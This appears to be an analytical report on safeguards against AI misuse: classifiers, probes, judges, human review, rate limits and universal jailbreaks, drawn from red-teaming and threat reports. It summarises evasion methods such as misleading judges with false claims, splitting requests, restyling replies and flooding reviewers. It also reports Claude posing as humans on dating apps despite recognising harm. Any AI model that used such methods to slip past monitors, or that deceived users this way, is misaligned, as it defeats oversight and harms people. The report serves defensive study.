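Probes also depend on the guarded model, but the evidence about them is more encouraging. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe's errors had limited overlap with a separate classifier's. They measured this on attacks recorded in advance, so nobody was adapting to the probe, but the complete system also held up well when red-teamers attacked it directly.

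Building a classifier from the same model it guards need not be a serious weakness either. In Anthropic's first large red-teaming exercise, Sharma, Tong and colleagues guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet with classifiers fine-tuned from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the system proved hard to break. But it also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so the exercise doesn't show how hard a more usable version would have been to break.

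A judge built on a different model avoids the problem, and so do human reviewers, unless they routinely accept the guarded model's own assessment.

### A detector that stays the same

A jailbreak that evades a detector works for as long as the detector stays the same, and attackers can share it. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Huang et al., 2025) measured this effect with 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month of data and left it unchanged. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. The researchers assumed that attackers did not know about the detector, so the rise reflects only the ordinary spread of new jailbreaks. An attacker targeting that detector could probably have raised its miss rate faster.

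Retraining the detector every week on its own labels reduced missed jailbreaks from 4% to 0.3%, at a false positive rate of 0.1%. This worked because most jailbreaks changed gradually, so the detector could recognise new variants and learn from them. Retraining fails against a completely new kind of attack, because the detector would label it harmless and then train on that label. A second method, meant to find such attacks, combined suspicious prompts with other questions known to be harmful and checked whether a model answered them. It missed more jailbreaks overall but found some that the retrained detector had missed.

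Prompted judges and human reviewers can respond to a new trick as quickly as to a new kind of harm, but a judge will keep the other weaknesses of its underlying model until the developer replaces that model.

### Text that a detector may take as instructions

A prompted judge reads both the policy and the attacker's text as words in its prompt, so the attacker can try to influence the verdict by writing to the judge. Li and colleagues sent the same attacks to Jev, the five prompted judges and two trained classifiers. When the requests were harmful, simple commands and self-justifications overturned at most 6% of any system's blocks.

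Changing the apparent purpose of a request worked much better. Adding one sentence overturned 56% of GPT-6 Astra's blocks but only 9% of Jev's. Li and colleagues point out that allowing such a message isn't necessarily a mistake, because the sentence also changes what the user is asking for.

The results were different for phishing emails, which a detector has to judge on several clues at once. False claims that the email had already passed a check made Jev miss 19% to 29% of the emails it had previously flagged. Another misleading statement made Llama Guard 3, a trained classifier, miss 62% of the phishing it had previously caught, but made the other trained classifier, Prompt Guard 2, more likely to flag the emails. A developer therefore can't assume that training a language model to classify will stop it from responding to instructions in the text.

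A detector may do what the attacker asks. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, found that two of ten safety models sometimes answered harmful requests instead of labelling them. A probe or an encoder cannot do this because it outputs only scores, though misleading text can still lower those scores. Human reviewers know that commands in a chat are not addressed to them, but they may believe a false story.

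### How attackers can exploit human review

Many services send uncertain cases to human reviewers, which can stop attacks that weaken an automated detector without completely fooling it. In one of Li and colleagues' tests, an attack softened Jev's response to 19 of 79 harmful requests, and seven of them passed. Jev's confidence was low in all seven, so sending low-confidence verdicts to reviewers would have caught them.

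The same rule lets an attacker overload the reviewers. On the imagined service, 63 reviewers have about three minutes for each of the 10,090 daily flags. If an attacker used 1,000 accounts to send 20 borderline messages each, the queue would grow to about 30,000 flags and the time for each would fall to one minute. Grouping flags by account and reading the most serious first would limit the damage.

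Attackers can also mislead reviewers by controlling what context they see. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025) tested models on 50 difficult biology questions that safety-trained models usually refuse. GPT-5 answered 1.3% of them correctly when asked directly. When a weaker model split the questions into innocent-looking parts and combined GPT-5's replies, the share rose to between 45% and 51%. A reviewer who saw only one of those parts would have little reason to flag it.

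Attackers can also exploit gaps in reviewers' expertise, because they choose the subject. Suppose reviewers catch 95% of scams but only half of dangerous chemistry requests. If chemistry requests are rare, the reviewers' average catch rate will be close to 95%, but they will still miss half the requests from an attacker who asks only about dangerous chemistry.

Finally, a reviewer may be working for the attacker. If one of the 63 reviewers on duty were dishonest, random assignment would send them about 1.6% of the attacker's flags, whereas letting reviewers choose their own cases could allow them to clear every one. Random assignment and a second reader therefore matter even when the team is well trained. Insiders with access to unblocked models, as Anthropic's contractors had, could also cause harm without clearing any flags.

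### What a limit on attempts is worth

If each attempt has probability p of getting past a detector, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 1%, an attacker who can make 200 attempts has an 87% chance of success. With the same detector, the chance falls to about 3% if the service closes the account after three failures.

The limit also affects innocent users. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, each account would get about seven false flags a year. A rule that closes an account after three flags in total would therefore close about 98% of innocent accounts within a year, even if the flags fell at random. A limit of three flags in one day would be more reasonable, because it would close only about four innocent accounts a week across the whole imagined service. But a patient attacker could then make two attempts a day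 and complete 200 in 100 days. The limit would still give the developer more than three months to notice the attempts or retrain the detector.

The usual objection is that attackers will open new accounts. With three attempts on each, an attacker would need about 34 accounts on average to succeed once. There is good evidence that determined groups can get many more. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's replies for training their own models. One reselling network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and replaced those that Anthropic banned.

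Account limits still make attacks take longer. If opening an account takes 15 minutes, opening 34 takes less than nine hours, but if identity checks raise the time per account to five hours, it takes 170 hours. Clymer and colleagues suggest measuring this added time separately. Red-teamers who trigger a ban keep their accounts, but the developer adds the time it would take to replace those accounts. A second team estimates that time by trying to get past the identity checks.

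Attacks that need many queries can require a very large number of accounts. If the classifier had flagged a tenth of the 660,000 queries in UK AISI's search, an attacker limited to three flags per account would have needed 22,000 accounts, which is close to the total Anthropic found across all three companies.

Using many accounts can also make attackers easier to detect. Anthropic traced some of the fraudulent accounts through shared payment methods, coordinated timing and repeated patterns in their prompts. UK AISI likewise recommends looking for suspicious patterns across many interactions, because improving a classifier that judges each interaction separately may not stop UK AISI's own search method.

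Limiting users' attempts helps much less when an attacker can search for a working attack elsewhere. Someone who has practised on a copy of the detector, or bought a working jailbreak, may need only one attempt.

### How safety judges perform on unfamiliar text

Developers usually test a safety judge by comparing its labels with human labels on a fixed set of replies. Agreement may be much lower on replies to new attacks. Jeon and colleagues cite the most pessimistic measurement of this, from *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn and colleagues, 2026). Schwinn and colleagues attacked four open models with five methods, then compared human labels for 6,642 of the replies with the verdicts of four trained judges.

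On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, the judges were right only slightly more often than chance. Moving the threshold did not solve the problem. For one judge and model, the probability that a harmful reply scored higher than a harmless one ranged from 48% to 64% depending on the attack (50% is chance).

These figures overstate how often judges fail in general. People labelled only replies that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, so the test left out nearly all the obvious refusals. The judges were also older open models. The result is a serious reason to doubt judges on difficult replies, but it does not show that modern judges do no better than chance on ordinary traffic.

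Combining judges did not reliably help, because they often made the same mistakes. Three of the judges were right 51% to 59% of the time overall, but only 17% to 30% of the time when all the others were wrong. An attacker who has a copy of one judge may therefore find inputs that also fool another. Judges can also disagree widely on unfamiliar attacks. Jeon and colleagues' seven judges agreed little overall, and their kappa was below 0.10 on requests an attacker had split into parts.

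Schwinn and colleagues could not measure how much harm the judges missed among replies that the first judge had passed. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) measured missed harm more directly in *Know Thy Judge*. They took 100 replies, half of them harmful, and changed the style or added harmless text without removing the harmful content. The table shows the share of harmful replies that each judge missed.

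| Judge | Original | Rewritten as a story | Harmless text added |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 36% | 12% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 28% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 100% |

WildGuard was the most accurate judge on the original replies and the worst after the added text, so ordinary accuracy was a poor guide to exploitability. A stronger version of the change in the last column raised the HarmBench classifier's miss rate to 94%, so the classifier is less robust than that column suggests. Human labels for the restyled replies matched the original labels at least 99% of the time. People were therefore much less sensitive to style than the model judges, though the study did not test people on the added text.

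Judges can also change their verdicts without an attack. Many chatbots retrieve documents and add them to a user's request. In *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025), these documents changed the verdicts of input detectors in 3% to 24% of cases, and on average 72% of the changes were for the worse. The two gpt-oss models were more stable than the Llama Guard models at checking requests, but the smaller gpt-oss model was the least stable at checking replies. A developer therefore needs to test a detector on the kind of text it will check, whether requests or replies.

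Safety models can also be less accurate on new prompts. Young found that Qwen3Guard, the most accurate of the ten safety models overall, correctly classified 91.0% of public test prompts but only 33.8% of 145 newly written ones. Young suggests that some models may have been trained on the public prompts. However, many of the new prompts hid harmful requests behind business or research purposes, so they may also have been harder. Granite Guardian 3.2's accuracy fell by only 6.5 percentage points.

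### When the grader is the weakest part

Measuring exploitability requires judging which attacks succeeded. In large red-teaming exercises, a language model usually does this, and red-teamers can exploit that model too.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues offered up to $15,000 to red-teamers who could get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. For each question, language models produced a rubric, a list of details found in an unguarded model's answers. Another model then awarded points for these details in the red-teamers' answers. An answer passed if it earned at least half the points of an average unguarded answer. For most of the exercise, red-teamers could resubmit once after learning which answers had passed.

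According to the researchers, the most successful entries mainly exploited this grading rather than defeating the classifiers. Some participants reworded a question until it was largely innocent, and others obtained very long answers that collected points because of their length. The researchers believe many high-scoring answers were much less useful than an unguarded model's.

Anthropic had an interest in this conclusion, but one of its other measurements supports it. The researchers gave a random 10% of the red-teamers' queries to a model with no safety training. Only about 16% produced a successful answer, probably because participants had changed the questions so much to get past the safeguards. With both classifiers in place, the figure was 0.5%. It should be compared with the 16%, since most of these queries would have failed even without safeguards.

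Another entry seemed to have answered everything, but it had benefited from a software fault that let up to 128 tokens through after the classifier had flagged the reply. A real attacker could have used this weakness in the deployment, whereas fooling the grader would gain them nothing.

The more attempts an attack makes, the more likely a grading error is to produce a false success. Suppose an attack makes 10,000 attempts at one question and every reply is harmless. If the grader mislabels one in a thousand harmless replies as harmful, the chance of at least one false success is more than 99.99%. Schwinn and colleagues found this problem with an attack that relies on repeated sampling. To correct for it, they multiplied the reported success rate by the judge's precision, so a reported rate of 80% with a precision of 40% becomes 32%. In one comparison, the correction moved the attack that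 had looked strongest to last place.

This correction removes only false successes. The disguise that fooled the detector may also cause a grader to miss a harmful answer, which would make the safeguard look stronger than it is. Sharma, Tong and colleagues acknowledge that their rubric could make both kinds of error. In later tests, they first converted disguised answers into plain English and required a model to confirm that each one addressed the original question.

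Robustness figures based on automated grading therefore estimate the combined performance of the detector and the grader. Comparisons between two systems can mislead even with the same grader if the systems' replies differ in length or style. People should read the entries that appear to succeed and a sample of those that appear to fail. This need not take long. Participants in Anthropic's exercise submitted 113 reports, so a first reading would take about 57 hours, assuming ten answers per report and three minutes per answer. Experts would need longer to decide whether the technical answers would work, but they could concentrate on the few that determine the result.

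## Universal jailbreaks and the argument for human review

An ordinary jailbreak may give an attacker one harmful answer, but a universal jailbreak works on most harmful questions in a domain, so the attacker can reuse it or share it. Sharma, Tong and colleagues worry more about universal jailbreaks than single successes because non-experts can't tell a correct answer from a wrong one, so a method that works only now and then is of little use to them. They add that difficult projects have many steps, and an attacker with a universal jailbreak can get detailed instructions for most of them.

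Finding a universal jailbreak is much more worthwhile if it can be shared. If one skilled person spends 50 hours finding one and 1,000 people use it, that is three minutes of work per user.

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which describes the stricter protections introduced with Claude Opus 4, assumes that someone trying to build a biological or chemical weapon would need answers to dozens of questions over weeks or months. Even a weak detector should have many chances to catch such a project. If the project needs 30 answers and the detector has an independent 10% chance of catching each harmful exchange, it has a 96% chance of catching at least one. But a universal jailbreak removes that independence, because an attack that gets the first answer past the detector will probably get the other 29 past it too.

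This leads to an argument for relying more on people:

1. A universal jailbreak makes the guarded model answer most harmful questions in a domain.
2. An automated judge that reads the same text tends to fail as well.
3. Automated flags are therefore least reliable where the harm is greatest.
4. People do not share this failure.
5. Developers should therefore rely less on automated detectors and more on human reviewers.

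The argument also assumes that the most harmful misuse involves jailbreaks and that reviewers see the exchanges the detectors missed. The list omits both assumptions.

### How much effort a universal jailbreak takes

Universal jailbreaks exist, but the effort needed to find one varies widely. Sharma, Tong and colleagues reported in January 2025 on a bounty programme in which 405 invited red-teamers spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% interval about 3,200 to 7,400) attacking an early version of Constitutional Classifiers. None of them got the model to answer all ten forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

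Anthropic then held a public demonstration with eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 participants who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four got past them on all eight. They each took at least 33 hours, and 50 on average.

Even these jailbreaks did not work automatically on each new question. Participants who had answered seven questions needed at least three more hours for the eighth, and the sixth took at least 40 rounds of feedback from the automated grader. A real attacker would have no grader to confirm that a technical answer was right. On average, the answers that passed contained about 70% as many of the expected details as an unguarded model's answers, though some of that gap may be because participants moved on as soon as an answer passed. Anthropic warns that the classifiers it later deployed were smaller and tuned to flag fewer harmless requests,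 so they might be easier to beat.

The UK AI Security Institute measures the effort needed to jailbreak a model in hours of expert work. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* found a 40-fold difference between two models released six months apart. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the work of the institute's red team, Davies gives the times as about 10 minutes for the earlier model and more than seven hours for the later one. The team still broke every model it tested. Davies attributes the improvement mainly to developers' investment in safeguards, since more capable models were only slightly more robust.

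More recent results do not show another jump of that size. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that UK AISI developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards in six hours. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but the institute could not verify the final version. According to the security vendor Penligent, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 states that UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI fixed the jailbreaks the institute reported.

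These times are only a rough guide to how long a criminal would need. UK AISI's testers are unusually skilled and sometimes have unusual access. OpenAI, for example, let them see unreleased prototypes and the written reasoning of its internal safety monitors for tests of its biological safeguards.

An attacker can also look for the weakest model. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each broken for less than $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were not broken under the same conditions. UK AISI's success against GPT-5.6 before its launch suggests that a model can withstand this test and still be vulnerable to other attacks.

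Developers can make the guarded model harder to jailbreak. OpenAI used more than 700,000 A100 GPU-hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. It reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The premise that universal jailbreaks defeat the guarded model is therefore true, but against the best-defended systems these attacks now take substantial resources and may stop working after the next update.

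### Twenty-one findings against four systems

The largest published set of attacks on complete systems comes from Cunningham and colleagues, who compared four generations of Anthropic's classifiers in January 2026. They counted an attack as a high-risk finding if it got the model to answer at least six of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. The intervals below are 95% Poisson intervals calculated from the published counts.

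| System | Attempts | High-risk findings | Findings per million attempts | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 10 to 32 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 1.1 to 32 |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 2.9 to 21 |
| Cascade of a probe and a classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28 |

All four intervals overlap. If the oldest and newest systems were equally vulnerable, chance would favour the newest by at least this much about 15% of the time. Pooling the three newer systems, which had 8 findings in 993,000 attempts, gives somewhat stronger evidence. A gap that large between them and the oldest system would arise by chance between 4% and 5% of the time. The results give moderate support to the change from separate classifiers to an exchange classifier, but they cannot rank the three newer systems.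 Reliably distinguishing a rate of 8.8 per million from one of 5.1 would take roughly 8 million attempts on each system.

The true uncertainty is larger, because the intervals assume independent attempts, but one person may send thousands of variations on a single idea. The newest system received about 114 attempts per hour of red-teaming. Conditions also changed between tests. The systems guarded three different Claude models, and for the last two tests Anthropic replaced half of the questions, raised the top reward to $35,000 and paid less for attacks that got answers to only some of the questions.

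Some of the attacks were universal in the strictest sense, meaning that they got answers to all eight questions. Red-teamers found four such attacks on the oldest system, after an average of 27 hours each by their own account, and one on the exchange classifier, after 100 hours. They found none on either cascade. However, experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the cascade of two classifiers, using automated tools and a great deal of effort. It is encouraging that red-teamers found none on the newest system in 1,736 hours, but a more determined team might still find one.

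### Whether a judge fails on the same text

Automated detectors can catch most of the jailbreaks that the guarded model fails to refuse. Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested a set of jailbreak attempts that they had kept out of training. Claude refused 14% of them on its own and more than 95% with classifiers, so the classifiers must have stopped about 94% of the attempts that Claude did not refuse.

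Anthropic's safeguards report describes a harder test, which used only those attacks from an earlier bounty that had extracted at least half as much detail as a model without safeguards would give. An older set of classifiers blocked 93.1% of these attacks, and the version Anthropic was preparing to release blocked 98.3%. Both tests used recorded attacks, so no attackers were adapting to the classifiers, but the results show that text which misleads a model often fails to mislead a detector.

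How much a second detector helps depends on how far its misses coincide with the first one's. If each detector misses a share m of attacks, and r is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is:

both miss = m² + r × m × (1 − m)

If two detectors each miss 10% of attacks (m = 10%) and their errors are unrelated, 1% of attacks would get past both. That share rises to 2.8% if the correlation between their errors, r, is 0.2, and to 5.5% if r is 0.5. The second detector adds nothing only if r is 1, and the argument for human review depends on r being close to 1.

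Cunningham and colleagues measured a related quantity, the rank correlation between detectors' scores, which is high when two detectors rank attacks in a similar order of suspicion. This correlation was lower between their linear probe and a separate classifier than between two separate classifiers. Combining the probe with the larger classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers. The researchers chose the weights for each combination on the same attacks they used to test it, which inflates the results a little, but equal weights did almost as well.

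The probe and the classifiers were trained on the same kind of data, so the difference probably comes from the probe's use of activations instead of text. A developer can use this difference to make shared failures less common.

A model's reply is also a poor guide to whether it recognised harm, since models sometimes answer questions that they themselves label harmful. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, describes a studio in China that ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude posed as human users. In a few of the exchanges that Anthropic sampled, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning, including when the other person disclosed a serious illness, but stayed in character in its reply. A detector that read the reasoning could have flagged these exchanges even though Claude did not refuse.

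The premise is still partly right. Judges of similar design often make the same mistakes, and UK AISI's automated search succeeded against both Anthropic's and OpenAI's classifiers. Using different kinds of detectors reduces but does not eliminate these shared weaknesses.

### Where automated flags are missing

Developers have put the most work into preventing catastrophic misuse, so an attacker who wants help with a weapon faces stronger detectors than one who wants abusive text. Davies reports that UK AISI needed about five hours to jailbreak one model on a narrow set of biological requests and about 10 minutes on other kinds of harm. The claim that flags are least reliable where harm is greatest does not account for this difference in effort by developers.

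Two cases in the threat report fit this pattern. In the first, a researcher in a region where Anthropic does not offer its services spent several weeks using Claude to plan experiments on adapting bird flu to mammals. The researcher exchanged thousands of messages, all with Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, because the classifiers on stronger models blocked such requests. Anthropic judged that these weaker models had mainly given clerical help. The second case began with a grant application for research on altering the chikungunya virus, and the classifier blocked every exchange connected with the request.

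In three other biological cases, the classifiers blocked little or nothing. One user took about an hour with Claude Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application for research on the virus family that includes smallpox. Two others worked on venoms and toxins that could lead to painkillers or weapons. None of them needed a jailbreak. Anthropic had designed the classifier to keep novices away from known biological weapons, but these users were doing advanced research on new compounds or on weakening a virus. Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm.

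The dating apps show the same gap in a more ordinary crime. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 artificial personas sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people, who were paying to talk to what they believed were real users. The instructions to Claude looked like those of a normal role-play or companion service. No single exchange showed that the recipients had been deceived or how the studio made its money.

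Serious harm can therefore go unflagged, but in these cases the cause was missing context or a deliberately narrow policy. A detector that resisted every jailbreak would have had the same problem. The threat report covers only operations that Anthropic discovered, so it can't show how much misuse depends on universal jailbreaks that nobody has noticed.

### What human reviewers get to see

Human reviewers are better than automated judges at assessing some disguised text. In the *Know Thy Judge* experiments, changes of style that misled automated judges hardly affected human labels. But reviewers mostly read exchanges that a detector has flagged, so an attack that evades the detector usually doesn't reach a reviewer.

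The obvious remedy is to have people read a random sample of unflagged exchanges. If a share p of the traffic consists of missed harmful exchanges, the number of readings needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one is:

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 ÷ p

The imagined service's detector misses 10 harmful exchanges among 10 million a day, so p is one in a million and the sample size n is about 3 million. A sample drawn from a single day could be slightly smaller, about 2.6 million. If a shared jailbreak raised the number of missed exchanges, a much smaller sample could be enough. The table is based on three minutes per reading.

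| Missed harmful exchanges a day | Readings for a 95% chance of finding one | Eight-hour shifts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3,000,000 | 18,750 |
| 100 | 300,000 | 1,875 |
| 1,000 | 30,000 | 188 |
| 10,000 | 3,000 | 19 |

Random audits are therefore a reasonable way to notice that a jailbreak has spread widely, but they have almost no chance of finding one careful attacker. The argument for human review depends more on finding that attacker, because a universal jailbreak kept private by one capable group may be the most dangerous kind.

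The figures also hold only if the reviewer recognises harm on sight. If the dating-app messages had gone through the imagined service, at about 170,000 a day, a random sample of 3,000 exchanges would have included about 50 of them. A reviewer could reasonably have passed every one as ordinary role-play.

A slower automated detector can make the audit more practical by selecting what people read. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes after-the-fact monitors that perform better than the real-time classifiers because they can use more time and computing power. Anthropic uses them to estimate how often attacks get through. If such a monitor picked out 1% of the imagined service's traffic, and that 1% contained five of the 10 missed exchanges, reviewers would need about 60,000 readings instead of 3 million. The monitor would cut their work by a factor of 50, though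 they would still need 375 shifts.

### Investigation and rapid retraining

Even if human reviewers can't replace the detectors, they can do work that the detectors do badly, such as investigating accounts, confirming that a new attack works, and supplying examples of it for retraining. This makes human judgement more valuable without requiring people to read a large share of the traffic.

Speed matters most when a jailbreak is public. Suppose one produces 10,000 harmful exchanges a day on the imagined service. Two reviewers who read 300 random exchanges a day between them would need ten days to have a 95% chance of finding an example, and by then the jailbreak would have produced 100,000. To find out sooner, Anthropic has offered between $1,500 and $26,000 for reports of universal jailbreaks, and it pays outside firms to watch public forums and black markets for them. For a jailbreak that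 takes 50 hours to find, the top reward would be $520 an hour, though a criminal buyer might offer more.

Once someone has confirmed an attack, retraining can be quick. In a method called jailbreak proliferation, a language model writes many variations on the reported attack, and the developer trains the classifier on them. Anthropic tested this on about 16,000 prompts from the earlier red-teaming, split by date. After training on variations of the older half, the success rate of attacks in the newer half fell from 11% to 0.53%. Creating the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took another hour or two, although deploying it could take days.

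The test probably overstates how well the method would work against a completely new idea, because both halves came from the same exercise and often from people with similar approaches. Anthropic says the method also helps against attacks unlike those in the training data, but less. The retrained classifier also flagged more harmless material. Its false positive rate on a set of advanced biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic expects that adding harmless examples would reduce this, but that work also needs people who know the subject.

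When retraining takes hours, most of the delay comes from discovery and deployment. If the jailbreak in the example goes unnoticed for ten days and the repair takes one, halving the repair time prevents 5,000 harmful exchanges, while halving the time to discovery prevents 50,000. Adding a person to look for new attacks may therefore do more good than adding one to read flags.

In 2025 Anthropic expected highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available on at most 10 to 20% of days, or up to 36 to 73 days a year. The gaps between jailbreaks would hinder a project that needs help over weeks or months, but a patient attacker could save questions for the days when one worked. The estimate excludes private jailbreaks. Anthropic thought an attacker was unlikely to find or buy one long before bounty hunters discovered it, but gave no figure.

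The chikungunya case shows what investigators can add after a classifier has blocked a request. The request was for one grant application, and the classifier could only refuse it. Because the research was to take place at a military institute, Anthropic's staff looked further. They found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from regions where Anthropic does not sell it. The platform also sent a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse. Neither a person nor a machine could have learned this from the original exchange alone.

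Investigators can also search by institution instead of waiting for a flag. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity associated with state institutions that it considers adversarial and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, so a rule that closed every such account would have been wrong in most cases.

Investigators' findings can improve the automated detectors. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had found through automated safeguards and human investigation, and had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It used the results to update its classifiers and extend its probes to more signs of high-risk behaviour.

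In the chikungunya case, Anthropic closed the platform's accounts in May 2026, worked with partners to take down the networks behind it, and warned other AI companies and governments. But the operator regained access within days, and within weeks was using subscriptions registered under new identities. Anthropic concluded that the only safe way to offer its most advanced biological capabilities is through programmes for trusted users. People would then do part of the checking before a conversation starts, when they can ask who the user is and which institution the work is for.
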